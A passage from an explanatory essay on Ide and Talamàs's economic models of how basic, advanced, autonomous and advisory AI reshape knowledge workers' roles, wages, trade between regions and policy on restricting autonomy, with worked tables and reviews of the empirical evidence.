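Basic AI roughly doubles the share of the whole population who are solvers, from 24% to 47%. Advanced AI cuts it to 15%.

### People who keep their role

Nearly everyone in the example changes partners, though most keep the same role. This affects how much they produce, even if they never deal with AI. A worker's productivity is the share of problems she can solve with her solver's help, which equals the solver's knowledge.

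| Person | Measure | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, knowledge 0 | Problems solved with help | 76% | 53% | 85% (AI solver) |
| Worker, knowledge 0.25 | Problems solved with help | 87% | 64% | 85% (AI solver) |
| Worker, knowledge 0.40 | Problems solved with help | 92% | 69% | 87% |
| Solver, knowledge 0.90 | Span of control | 2.96 | 3.48 (AI workers) | 4.18 |
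| Solver, knowledge 1 | Span of control | 8.47 | 3.48 (AI workers) | 13.33 (AI workers) |

With basic AI, everyone who was a solver before now supervises agents, so the remaining human workers have to turn to former workers for help. In the example, each remaining worker solves 23 fewer problems in every hundred than before, although none of them works with AI. Ide and Talamàs prove that basic AI makes every remaining worker less productive, whatever the distribution of knowledge. This does not determine what happens to their pay, because the price of their solvers' time also changes.

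The former solvers all end up with the same span of control, 3.48 agents each. This is an increase for about 71% of them, because their old workers knew less than the AI and needed more help. The best solvers end up with a smaller span than before, because agents need help more often than the excellent human workers they used to have.

Advanced AI instead improves the help that workers with knowledge below 0.19 get, because their solvers used to know less than the AI. Workers above that level get worse help. A worker who can solve half of all problems alone used to solve 95% with help and now solves 89%. Her solver is still a person but knows less than before, because the most knowledgeable solvers now supervise agents and the best of the rest help former solvers who have become workers.

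Every remaining solver gets a larger team. The solver with knowledge 0.90 in the table still helps only people, but the least knowledgeable workers now take their questions to AI, and some former solvers have become workers who seldom need help.

These effects on bystanders rest on the assumption that every team can break up and re-form freely. In practice, a senior lawyer may keep helping the juniors she already knows, even if supervising agents would pay her more. The remaining workers keep their old solvers for as long as such relationships last.

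### Evidence from banks and law firms

Ide and Talamàs offer one anecdote from investment banking and one from law, both about basic AI. They give no comparable example of advanced AI pushing solvers back into routine work.

The banking example comes from *Inverted Apprenticeship*, a 2024 article by Beane and Anthony. Ide and Talamàs cite its observation that junior analysts become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that used to involve the juniors. This resembles the model's prediction that the best solvers stop supervising human workers and supervise agents instead. An investment bank is also a plausible setting for the model. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes Goldman Sachs in 2019 as a pyramid in which thousands of analysts built spreadsheets, fewer associates refined presentations and a few managing directors made the strategic decisions.

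However, Beane and Anthony observed surgeons and bankers to find out how senior people learn to use new technology without losing their standing. The seniors did so partly by changing how they worked with juniors, and most of the patterns that Beane and Anthony found harmed the juniors' own learning. In the model nobody learns anything, and seniors leave because agents have become cheap workers, so the distance between seniors and juniors could have a different cause in the study. The grants behind the study also appear to date from 2014 and 2015, so some of the fieldwork probably took place well before AI agents existed.

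The legal example is a survey of more than 200 mergers and acquisitions lawyers, published by the legal technology company Litera (2022). According to Ide and Talamàs, it found that AI had taken over routine work such as document review and let junior lawyers spend more time on legal analysis and clients. Ide and Talamàs see this as a case of basic AI moving people into problem solving.

The survey is weaker evidence than that suggests. Litera has a commercial interest in the answer, and it published the report in April 2022, before ChatGPT and before agents that could do a junior lawyer's work on their own. More importantly, a junior who spends more time with clients has not necessarily become a solver, which in the model means taking on the problems that other workers, human or AI, could not solve. Testing whether juniors become solvers would require records of who asks whom for help before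 and after a firm adopts AI, and neither source provides them.

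## Why is a population of AI agents unlike more people?

Ide and Talamàs argue that a million AI agents would affect the economy differently from a million immigrants, mainly because there can be a very large number of agents that all know the same things. Each agent in the model does exactly what a person with the same knowledge would do, but the agents' number and identical knowledge change people's roles, partners and wages. Agents also differ from immigrants in that somebody else receives their earnings. In the model, this affects who becomes rich but not anyone's role or wage.

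### Many agents with the same knowledge

A person's knowledge is available only during her own working hours. An AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so its knowledge can be used on every available chip at once. In *AI for Lawyers* (2021), quoted by Ide and Talamàs, Waisberg and Hudek write that a human speaker "can only be in one seminar at a time", while people can run as many copies of an AI as they want.

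Suppose a country without AI admits people who can each solve exactly 42.5% of problems. If there are as many of them as there would have been AI agents, natives end up in the same roles and earn the same wages as they would with AI, because a firm's profit depends only on what its workers and solver know and what they cost.

In the worked example, though, the newcomers would have to outnumber the natives, with 1.04 identical newcomers per native, the same ratio that makes compute plentiful. Ide and Talamàs point out that no human population is identical in this way, because people have different experiences. Immigration and offshoring can bring in a small group of similar people or a large group of varied people, but not a large group of identical ones.

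A large group as varied as the natives leaves wages unchanged. A group of identical newcomers does change them, but not by much if it is small. To see how the effect grows, add agents with knowledge 0.425 to the worked example a few at a time. Each agent gets stuck on 57.5% of its problems and so needs 0.2875 of a solver's time. With μ agents per person, the line ẑ between human workers and solvers must satisfy

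½(ẑ − ẑ²/2) + 0.2875μ = 1 − ẑ.

Wages then follow from the same conditions as before.

| Agents per person | Price of an agent | Lowest human wage | Problems solved with help, worker with knowledge 0.25 | Problems solved with help, worker with knowledge 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.357 | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.557 | 0.345 | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.302 | 74.8% | 99.3% |
| 1.04 or more | 0.425 | 0.267 | 64.2% | she is now a solver |

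With one agent for every ten people, most workers who know more than the agents remain workers. They still get the best solvers, and someone with knowledge 0.60 gets a slightly better one than before because a few workers who know more than she does have become solvers. As agents multiply, they need more solvers, until everyone who knows more than the agents has left routine work. The remaining human workers all know less than the agents, so the best solvers help agents instead.

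The prediction that basic AI makes every remaining worker less productive holds only if compute is plentiful. With half an agent per person, some remaining workers become more productive and others less, as happens in the North with offshoring. If compute is not plentiful, AI should look more like added labour.

### Why the best model displaces the others

People at every level of knowledge find work in this economy, but weaker AI models do not. Suppose one model can solve 85% of problems and another can solve 42.5%, and an agent running either model needs one unit of compute. That unit earns 0.85 when it runs the better model, so a firm that wants the weaker agent must also pay 0.85. A firm can hire a person who can solve 42.5% of problems for 0.607, so it would not pay 0.85 for an agent that knows no more.

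A less knowledgeable person still has a job because her time cannot be used to apply what someone else knows. But the compute that runs a weaker AI model could run a better one instead. Ide and Talamàs conclude that when several models need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the most advanced one.

Weaker models can stay in use if they need much less compute. In the example, the weaker agent is worth using if it costs less than a person with the same knowledge. This requires it to use less than 0.607/0.85, or about 71%, of the better agent's compute. Ide and Talamàs give GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, two small models from 2024, as examples of cheaper models that stayed in use alongside stronger ones.

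The more models there are with different levels of knowledge, the more a population of agents resembles a human one. In the extreme case, there would be a model for every level of knowledge, and compute needs would rise from one level to the next in the same proportion as human wages did before AI. Agents could then form teams with one another as people do, and human wages would stay at their pre-AI level. So how alike AI agents are depends on the cost of running different models, and agents could become more varied if small models became cheap enough.

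Ide and Talamàs offer some evidence that firms share models. They cite a 2024 survey of large American companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which 94% were customising existing models and 6% were building their own. Most companies were also designing their software to make switching models easy. General models had already beaten specialised ones in some fields. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT outperformed BloombergGPT, a model trained for finance, on various financial tasks.

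This evidence shows that firms prefer buying a general model to building a specialised one, but it does not show that they all buy the same one. Ide and Talamàs's own examples include the payments company Klarna, which used OpenAI's models, and the investment firm Bridgewater, which used Anthropic's. Variety in models does little harm to the theory if rival models can solve much the same problems, but it matters more if each can solve problems that the others cannot, because the agents would then be less alike.

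A better AI model can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready. Old and new robots work side by side for years, because a better design does not improve the arms already in the factory. A robotic arm that fits windscreens may also need new parts and programming before it can fit dashboards.

### What a copy costs

AI with a knowledge level of 0.425 cuts the wage of a person with the same knowledge from 0.575 to 0.425, which is what she would produce alone. The 0.150 she loses is a scarcity rent, which she earned because solvers wanted workers like her and the supply of them was limited.

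This worker's loss is a gain for the solvers who hire workers like her. A solver's income equals the number of problems she solves herself, plus what her workers could have produced alone, minus their wages. The best solver can solve everything and spends half a unit of time on each problem, so she solves two problems whoever her workers are. Before AI, her 8.47 workers earned 6.89, which was 0.42 more than the 6.47 they could have produced alone, so she kept 2 − 0.42 = 1.58. AI workers earn exactly what they would produce alone, so she keeps the full 2.

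Immigrants as varied as the natives would leave these rents intact, because they would include solvers as well as workers.

Agents have a low price in the model because there are more of them than people can work with, so they earn no scarcity rent. The low price does not depend on firms being able to make more agents, since the amount of compute is fixed, just as the number of people is. The price of 0.425 is not the cost of electricity and chips, and could be well above it. In that case owners would want to build more, but Ide and Talamàs leave such investment to future research.

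Because agents have a price, many firms do better without them. In the worked example with AI at 0.425, about 70% of people never work with an agent. Ide and Talamàs contrast this with computers and email, which nearly all firms adopted.

### Who receives the income

An immigrant keeps her wages, but the income from an AI agent goes to whoever owns the compute. In an economy with 2.25 agents per person, each generating an income of 0.425, the owners of compute receive 0.956 per person. Total wages are 0.760 per person, up from 0.692 before AI, so the owners of compute receive 56% of all income.

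If the newcomers were people, they would receive the 0.956 themselves and natives would still earn 0.760. The natives' gain of about 10% corresponds to the immigration surplus. It is much larger than the surpluses in the immigration examples because the group of newcomers is so much larger.

Further compute does not raise wages, because every new agent works alone and its owner receives the full 0.425 it produces. Labour's share of income keeps falling even though no wage falls.

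In the model, wages and occupations don't depend on who owns the compute, because there is always more work to do and output always sells at the same price. In a real economy, ownership could matter. If the owners live elsewhere, the compute could add to a region's workforce but bring little local demand, like the Czech commuters who spent most of their pay at home. If local people own it, they receive earnings that would otherwise have gone to newly arrived workers.

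### How AI differs from offshoring

Offshoring and basic AI both turn some of the richer country's workers into solvers. In the poorer country, offshoring resembles advanced AI because both turn some solvers into workers. Ide and Talamàs show that the similarity does not extend to people who keep their roles.

The table compares the earlier offshoring example, in which the best person in the South can solve 75% of problems, with AI that can solve 42.5% and AI that can solve 85%.

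| Person who keeps her role | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best remaining worker in the North | Offshoring | solves 98% with help | solves 100% |
| Best remaining worker | Basic AI | solves 93% with help | solves 70% |
| Weakest remaining solver in the South | Offshoring | 2.5 workers | 2.0 workers |
| Weakest remaining solver | Advanced AI | 2.5 workers | 3.1 workers |
| Best solver in the South | Offshoring | 4.4 workers | 2.7 workers |
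| Best solver | Advanced AI | 8.5 workers | 13.3 workers |

Offshoring leaves the best northern solvers free to help the best remaining workers, while basic AI draws them away to supervise agents. Offshoring also takes the best workers away from southern solvers. With advanced AI, human solvers instead no longer have to help the least knowledgeable workers.

Researchers could test the theory's account of these differences with records of who helps whom. Data on occupations cannot distinguish basic AI from offshoring, because a rise in the number of people who solve problems for others would fit either.

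The difference is still one of degree, because a foreign workforce would have the same effect as AI if it were large enough and its members all knew the same things. However, AI that can only give advice has no clear counterpart in immigration or offshoring, as Ide and Talamàs note.

### How AI changes trade between two regions

AI can also change offshoring itself. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) study a world with two regions, the Advanced Economy and the Emerging Economy, which correspond to the North and the South in the offshoring example. Before AI, the North specialises in solving problems and the South in routine work. IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) gives the example of multinationals that moved call centres to countries such as India and the Philippines but kept their research laboratories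 in the United States.

The model places all compute in the North, because most data centres are in rich countries. Ide and Talamàs find that basic AI reduces the North's net exports of problem solving and may make it an importer. Advanced AI increases those exports.

Adding AI to the offshoring example shows both results. The North's net supply of solver time is the time its people and agents supply minus the time its workers use. The table gives the amounts per northerner, each of whom has one unit of working time.

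| | Solver time the North supplies | Solver time the North uses | Net exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.360 | 0.218 | 0.143 |
| AI at 0.425 | 0.467 | 0.533 | −0.066 |
| AI at 0.85 | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.313 |

(The figures are rounded.)

Basic AI gives the North a large number of new workers that need help. More northerners become solvers, but not enough to meet the demand, so southerners who can solve more than 70% of problems supervise agents in the North. So the South switches from importing problem solving to exporting it.

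AI with a knowledge level of 0.85 knows more than anyone in the South, so all southerners become workers. The least knowledgeable workers in both regions, those below 0.511, get help from agents in the North, and the rest get help from northern solvers. The North's exports of problem solving more than double.

The direction of trade depends on where the compute is. If the compute in this example were in the South, basic AI would raise the North's net exports to 0.300, and advanced AI would make the North an importer. The location of the compute would not affect wages, because a team can work across the border as easily as within one region. A reversal of trade would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, of who gains from AI.

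These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that they fit actual trade. Ide and Talamàs's replication code (2025) reproduces the paper's figures from the model, without outside data.

Whether an AI counts as basic or advanced also depends on whether teams can cross borders. When they cannot, the knowledge level that separates workers from solvers is 0.764 in the North and 0.551 in the South. An AI that can solve 65% of problems is then basic in the North, where it knows as much as a worker, and advanced in the South, where it knows as much as a solver. It moves northerners into problem solving and southerners into routine work. When teams can cross the border, the threshold is 0.640 in both regions, so the same AI is advanced in both. The claim that one AI can move people into different kinds of work in rich and poor countries therefore assumes, as Ide and Talamàs acknowledge,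 that firms do not form international teams.

### What a regional ban on autonomous AI would do

Governments may want to protect less knowledgeable workers by allowing AI to give advice but not to work on its own. Ide and Talamàs find that restricting AI in this way worldwide shifts its benefits towards these workers. The same restriction in the South alone does little for them and harms the most knowledgeable southerners.

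The reason is the price of compute. If agents could not work alone anywhere, any compute not needed for advice would sit idle, and the price would fall to zero. A person who knows nothing could then get free advice from an AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, and keep all of the output. If only the South bans autonomous AI, agents can still work alone in the North, so a unit of compute still costs 0.425 everywhere. At that price, AI advice is not worth buying, even for the least knowledgeable southerner.

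Suppose the ban stops southerners from supervising agents but still lets them join human teams in either region. In the example, the lowest wage rises only from 0.267 to 0.270, whereas it would be 0.425 under a worldwide restriction. The best southerner, who would have earned 1.13 supervising agents, has to help people instead and earns about 1.10.

Ide and Talamàs conclude that only countries that host compute can meaningfully regulate AI's autonomy. That leaves poorer countries dependent on rules made elsewhere, and the economists call for global coordination. A worldwide restriction would also reduce total output, so the countries that host the compute would have to give up some income for it to work.

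## Does it matter whether AI works alone or only gives advice?

So far, we have assumed that AI agents can do anything that a person with the same knowledge can do. Many AI systems are more limited, for technical or legal reasons. Ide and Talamàs therefore also study non-autonomous AI, which can help a person who is stuck but cannot attempt any work itself. One of their examples is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to a programmer as she writes. They find that non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, whereas autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

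### When advice is free

Compute that nobody needs for advice now sits idle, which makes advice free, as under the worldwide restriction described earlier.

A worker who takes this advice earns z_AI, however little she knows, so wages can't fall below z_AI when the advice is free. In the worked example, the lowest wage before AI was 0.357, so an AI that can solve fewer than 35.7% of problems has no users and no effect.

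To see who uses a better one, let x be the knowledge of the best worker with an AI solver, y the line between workers and human solvers, and C the pay of the weakest human solver. Three conditions determine them:

- Demand for human solvers' time equals supply: ½[(y − y²/2) − (x − x²/2)] = 1 − y.
- A worker at x earns the same with either kind of solver: y − ½(1 − x)C = z_AI.
- A person at y earns the same in either role: 1 − ½(1 − y)(C + y − x) = C.

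With z_AI = 0.425, the solution is x = 0.101, y = 0.807 and C = 0.850. Only the least knowledgeable tenth of the population uses the AI. Someone with knowledge 0.25 could also get free advice from the AI, but she already earned 0.474 with a human solver. She still gains slightly, because fewer people now compete for human solvers' time, which makes their help cheaper. Everyone who was a worker before AI earns more, and almost everyone who was a solver earns less.

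With z_AI = 0.85, x rises to 0.733 and y to 0.982. Nearly three quarters of people now use AI advice and each earn 0.85, while fewer than 2% remain solvers. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, calls this kind of outcome the "great compression". People with knowledge above about 0.80 are worse off.

In the model, a worker can pass on each problem only once, so if she asks the AI and it fails, she cannot then ask a person. Some people who know less than the AI therefore still prefer a human solver. Without this limit, everyone who knows less than the AI would ask it first. Ide and Talamàs argue that the least knowledgeable would still prefer non-autonomous AI and the most knowledgeable would still prefer autonomous AI. However, a good non-autonomous AI could then also help experts, because their workers would bring them fewer questions.

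### Who prefers which kind of AI

The table compares the two kinds of AI, assuming 2.25 agents' worth of compute per person. The last three rows are averages per person.

| | No AI | Non-autonomous, 0.425 | Autonomous, 0.425 | Non-autonomous, 0.85 | Autonomous, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest wage | 0.357 | 0.425 | 0.267 | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Highest wage | 1.578 | 1.556 | 2.000 | 1.239 | 2.000 |
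| Total wages | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.760 | 0.871 | 0.713 |
| Income from compute | 0 | 0 | 0.956 | 0 | 1.913 |
| Total output | 0.692 | 0.696 | 1.716 | 0.871 | 2.626 |

When AI can solve 85% of problems, a person who knows nothing produces 0.85 with either kind of AI, but the help costs her 0.425 if the AI is autonomous and nothing if it only gives advice. When AI can solve only 42.5% of problems, autonomous AI gives no advice. She then depends on a human solver with knowledge 0.533, and half of her output pays for that person's time.

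The most knowledgeable person earns 2 by supervising autonomous agents. Non-autonomous AI cannot do routine work for her, so she has to hire people, and free advice from AI has raised their wages.

Output is lower when AI only gives advice than when it works autonomously, because most of the compute goes unused. Workers use about 2% of it when the AI can solve 42.5% of problems and about 10% when it can solve 85%. Adding compute widens the gap in output, since only autonomous agents can use more of it.

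Total wages follow a different pattern. Making AI non-autonomous lowers them from 0.760 to 0.696 in the first case, where the AI is basic, but raises them from 0.713 to 0.871 in the second, where it is advanced. People as a group therefore gain more from a basic AI when it is a cheap worker than when it is a free adviser, and the reverse is true of an advanced AI.

### An older meaning of "non-autonomous"

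In Ide and Talamàs's May 2024 draft, non-autonomous AI can attempt work but cannot finish it without a person. Each problem has two parts, one requiring knowledge that varies between people and the other requiring knowledge that everyone has and AI lacks entirely. For instance, an AI might be able to draft a contract but not to tell what the client really wants.

Every problem an agent attempts now needs some human time, so one person can support 1/h agents, or two in the worked example. The team can use whichever is greater, her knowledge or the AI's. Compute is again free, because it cannot produce anything without a person and there is more of it than people can supervise. Her wage is therefore

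w(z) = (1/h) × max(z, z_AI).

Everyone becomes a solver who supervises AI workers. With z_AI = 0.425, the lowest wage is 0.85, twice the level under the published definition, and the highest is 2. But an AI that can solve only 10% of problems lowers the wage at the bottom from 0.357 to 0.20, because the experts who used to help the least knowledgeable now supervise free AI agents.

Under both definitions, compute is free and the least knowledgeable earn higher wages than they would with autonomous AI, but almost all the other results differ. Under the published definition, most people remain workers, and the most knowledgeable would prefer autonomous AI. Under the older one, nobody remains a worker, and in the worked example only the owners of compute would earn more if the AI were autonomous.

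Even the headline result changed. IESE Business School's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024), a summary based on the older definition, told readers that more knowledgeable people gain more from non-autonomous AI. The published paper reaches the opposite conclusion. (The summary was too simple even for the older model. With z_AI = 0.425, the person at the bottom gains 0.49 and the person at the top 0.42, while someone on the old line between workers and solvers gains 0.71.)

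So two AIs that both "need a human" can fit different definitions. A chatbot that answers questions resembles the published definition. A coding agent that writes a program for someone to check is closer to the older one, which also assumes that everybody can supply what the AI lacks. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Coding agents helped people complete an initial task, but those people understood the resulting code less well and were not prepared to extend it without an agent. If people have to do the work to be able to judge it, they may become worse supervisors the more they delegate.

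### Does autonomy reconcile the evidence?

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between AI that works alone and AI that only gives advice to reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Experiments with AI assistants suggest that AI helps the least skilled workers most, while data on job advertisements suggest that it replaces them.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of an AI assistant. It covers 5,172 customer-support staff of a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies during chats. Staff could ignore these suggestions, and did so more often than not. They received access at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in performance between staff who had the assistant and those still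 waiting for it.

Access to the AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of staff and zero for the most skilled fifth, whose work fell slightly in quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gains were largest for relatively rare problems and that customers asked to speak to a manager less often, both of which fit the idea of AI as a solver.

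*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where the weakest staff improved the most. Among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. This decline cannot occur in the model, where an expert loses nothing by having access to advice she doesn't need. At Alibaba, the assistant seems to have disrupted the way the best staff handled several chats at once. Garicano lists other studies in which the least skilled gained most. In one, AI advice on where to find customers narrowed the skill gap between taxi drivers by 14%.

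For evidence on the other side, *Employer and Employee Responses to Generative AI* (Berger, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that were more and less exposed to generative AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to a later summary, Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026), the data came from more than 60,000 employer websites. Weekly job postings at the most exposed firms fell by as much as 18.9%. Firms advertised fewer jobs for administrators, junior analysts and entry-level office staff, and more for senior technical staff and managers. Firms that do a lot of research and development, however, cut hiring at every level.

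Ide and Talamàs read the first group of studies as evidence about non-autonomous AI and the second as evidence about basic autonomous AI. This reading fits, but there are several reasons to think it doesn't yet explain why the two groups conflict.

The timing fits the model poorly, because when ChatGPT came out it could answer questions but not do a junior analyst's job, which made it non-autonomous by the model's definition. Ide and Talamàs say that firms *perceive* generative AI as a basic co-worker. Firms may well have stopped hiring because they expected autonomous AI later, but the model compares economies that have already adjusted and does not include such expectations.

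One technology could also produce both findings. If an assistant makes support staff 15% more productive, 87 people can answer as many customers as 100 did before. A firm with a fixed number of customers would then advertise fewer junior jobs even though the AI only gives advice. The model rules this out by assuming there is always more work to do.

Productivity data cannot distinguish autonomous AI from AI that only gives advice. In the worked example, an AI that can solve 85% of problems raises the least knowledgeable person's success rate from 76% to 85% whether or not it is autonomous. Her pay does differ between the two cases, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay.

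The fall in hiring is uncertain. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign of a separate decline caused by AI in a large database of American job postings. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no reduction in postings in industries or firms that had adopted more AI, but it counted total postings, which could hide a shift from junior to senior jobs. By contrast, *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025) found, across 285 million postings, a relative fall of 12% in postings for the occupations that AI could most easily replace.

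A better test would give similar workers either an assistant or autonomous agents and then track the pay of junior and senior workers. The closest evidence to this is from software development. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares coding agents with assistants built into programming tools. Agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects that had not used AI before, and they made code more complex in all projects. But the study compares projects rather than people with different skills, and *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) notes a lack of evidence on how developers' experience affects the way they work with agents.

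### Should governments restrict autonomy?

If the model is right, a worldwide restriction on autonomous AI would make pay much more equal. With z_AI = 0.425, the highest wage is 7.5 times the lowest when AI is autonomous and 3.7 times when it is not. With z_AI = 0.85, the ratios are 4.7 and 1.5. In both cases, the restriction cuts total output by more than half. Ide and Talamàs present this as a trade-off and leave measuring it in a real economy to future research.

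A tax on income from compute could raise the lowest incomes as much as the restriction does without reducing output, because the amount of compute in the model is fixed. With z_AI = 0.425, a tax of about 17%, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would raise the lowest income from 0.267 to 0.425, the same as under the restriction. With z_AI = 0.85, a tax of 22% would be enough. This assumes that governments can tax the owners, who may live in another country, and would share out the money. Free advice would raise the wages of the least knowledgeable without any transfer.

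Advice would probably not stay free. Building and running data centres costs money, and no one would pay for them if compute earned nothing. Over time, owners would let the supply shrink until people paid enough for advice to cover its cost. Ide and Talamàs show that their results still hold if advice has a small price, but a high price would reduce the gains for the least knowledgeable workers. A tax on compute would also discourage investment, though a moderate tax would do so less than a rule that eliminates most uses of compute.

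The rule would also be hard to define. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers choose how much autonomy an AI has, and that its abilities do not automatically determine this. This supports the idea that governments could restrict autonomy. But the essay distinguishes five levels, and a law would have to draw a line between them. If the law only required a person to approve each result, firms could employ people to approve everything without reading it.

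The case for restricting AI to giving advice is stronger when AI is advanced. If AI is basic, the restriction lowers total wages, so the least knowledgeable workers gain partly at the expense of other workers.

### How autonomous is AI at work?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They show that people delegate a large share of tasks but are not moving steadily towards full delegation. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reports that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 32%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. On a broader measure, people collaborated with Claude in 52% of conversations and delegated in 45%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* adds that delegation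 was more common where businesses had connected Claude to their own software.

Coding agents work more independently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that the longest sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had completed 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to the newsletter The 5-Minute AI Decision, though they also interrupted the agent more often. These experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looked wrong, which is closer to management by exception.

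The same newsletter reports that the software company Docusign is aiming for much more: it wants AI to resolve 90% of its internal IT requests on its own. This is a target, and IT requests are more standardised than most work.

All these usage figures predate the models available in late 2026, so they probably understate how much work agents now do alone. They also cover only one company's products, and they count conversations or sessions, even though a single long task given to an agent may replace more human work than dozens of short chats.

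Some AI at work therefore acts alone, and some only gives advice. Ide and Talamàs expect the effects of this mixture to fall between their two cases, depending on the average autonomy of AI across the economy. But their account of prices suggests that this average could be misleading. If agents can work alone in software but only give advice in law, and there is enough software work to occupy the spare compute, then compute costs what it can earn in software. A junior lawyer has to pay that price for AI advice, even though no AI can do her job alone.

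## What if AI is strong in some skills and weak in others?

The model so far ranks people and AI on one scale of knowledge, so whoever knows more can solve every problem the others can. Real AI has more uneven skills than this. An agent may know the tax code better than any accountant and still misjudge what a client needs. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies problems that require two kinds of knowledge, where AI knows more than people about one and less about the other.

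In the paper's first version, wages fall when AI improves at what people do better, and rise when it improves at what it already does better. If AI started out behind people in everything and improved gradually, labour income would fall before it rose, which is the valley in the title. In the revised version of January 2026, improving AI at what people do better can also raise wages, depending on how well people and AI combine what they know.

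The model treats all people as identical to keep the problem manageable. It therefore has a single wage and cannot show how AI affects inequality between people.

### Four kinds of problem

Suppose a tax adviser's problems require knowledge of tax law and an understanding of the client's family. AI is better at the first and the adviser at the second. Each problem belongs to one of four groups. The numbers are invented for illustration.

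| Who can solve the problem alone | Typical case | Problems out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | simple law, simple family | 10 |
| Only the adviser | simple law, complicated family | 30 |
| Only the AI | complicated law, simple family | 30 |
| Neither | complicated law, complicated family | 30 |

On a single scale of knowledge, either the second or the third group would be empty.

Write F(a) for the share of problems that AI can solve alone, which is 0.40 here. As before, an agent costs what it would produce alone, which is also 0.40. The AI attempts every problem first and passes on the ones it cannot solve. Each of these takes the adviser as long as a fresh problem would, so she can support

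1/(1 − F(a)) agents,

or 1.67 in the example. This is the earlier formula for the span of control with a helping cost of 1.

The agents' own successes just cover their price, so the adviser's wage equals what she adds. She spends all her time on problems that the AI failed to solve, and therefore earns the probability that she can solve such a problem:

wage = Pr(human succeeds, given that AI fails) = 30/60 = 0.50.

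### Screening and integration

If the adviser worked alone, she would solve 40% of problems and earn 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from screening. The AI's first attempt removes 10 problems that she could have solved, but also 30 that she could not, before they reach her.

Screening helps only if people do better on the problems the AI fails to solve than on problems in general. Suppose instead that the AI and the adviser could both solve 25 of the 100 problems, each could solve another 15 that the other could not, and neither could solve the remaining 45. Each would still solve 40% working alone, but the adviser would solve only 25% of the problems that the AI failed to solve. She would therefore do better alone unless teamwork had some other benefit.

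In the original example, the order matters too. If the adviser went first and passed her failures to the AI, her wage would be 0.46 instead of 0.50, because she would spend time on problems that the AI could have solved.

The other source of value is integration, or combining partial solutions. Suppose that 12 of the 30 problems that neither can solve alone require only the AI's knowledge of the law and the adviser's understanding of the family. If the two can combine what they know, she solves 42 of the 60 problems that reach her, and her wage rises to 0.70. The other 18 remain unsolved because they require more knowledge of the law, or of families, than either partner has.

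### When better AI raises wages

If the AI gets better at understanding families but remains worse at it than the adviser, it can solve 10 more problems alone. The adviser could have solved two of them by herself because they involve simple law, but not the other eight, which involve complicated law.

Without integration, those eight problems would have taken up her time and stayed unsolved. Once the AI handles them, she can spend that time on other problems. She now solves 28 of the 50 that reach her, so her wage rises from 0.50 to 0.56. In general, such an improvement raises the wage if people could have solved a smaller share of the problems it removes than of all the AI's failures. Here the shares are 20% and 50%. If the adviser could have solved eight of the 10 removed problems instead of two, her wage would have fallen to 0.44.

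With full integration, she and the AI could already solve all 10 together. The improvement then removes only problems she would have helped solve, so her wage falls from 0.70 to 0.64.

Improving the AI's knowledge of the law raises her wage in both cases. Suppose the improvement lets the AI solve on its own 10 problems that the two could not solve even together, and lets them solve three more by combining their knowledge.

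| | AI solves alone | Wage without integration | Wage with full integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| AI better at law, its strength | 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| AI better at families, its weakness | 50% | 0.56 | 0.64 |

In the January 2026 version, helping with a problem takes less time than attempting a new one, but the contrast is the same. Ide and Talamàs show that, without integration, progress in AI's weak skill raises wages whenever AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong skill. The further ahead AI is, the larger the share of its newly solved problems that people could not have solved.

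### Three ways a problem can change

Each of these results combines three possible transitions. A problem that nobody could solve may become solvable by a person and AI together, or by AI alone. A problem that needed a person may become solvable by AI alone. The table shows how each transition changes the wage, which equals labour's marginal product (the output that one more person would add). In each case, the wage starts at 0.70, its level with full integration, and one problem in a hundred makes the transition.

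| Before | After | What happens to human time | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | Solved together | the same time now produces a solution | 0.717 |
| Unsolved | Solved by AI alone | people no longer waste time on it | 0.712 |
| Solved with a person's help | Solved by AI alone | people lose a success but gain time | 0.695 |

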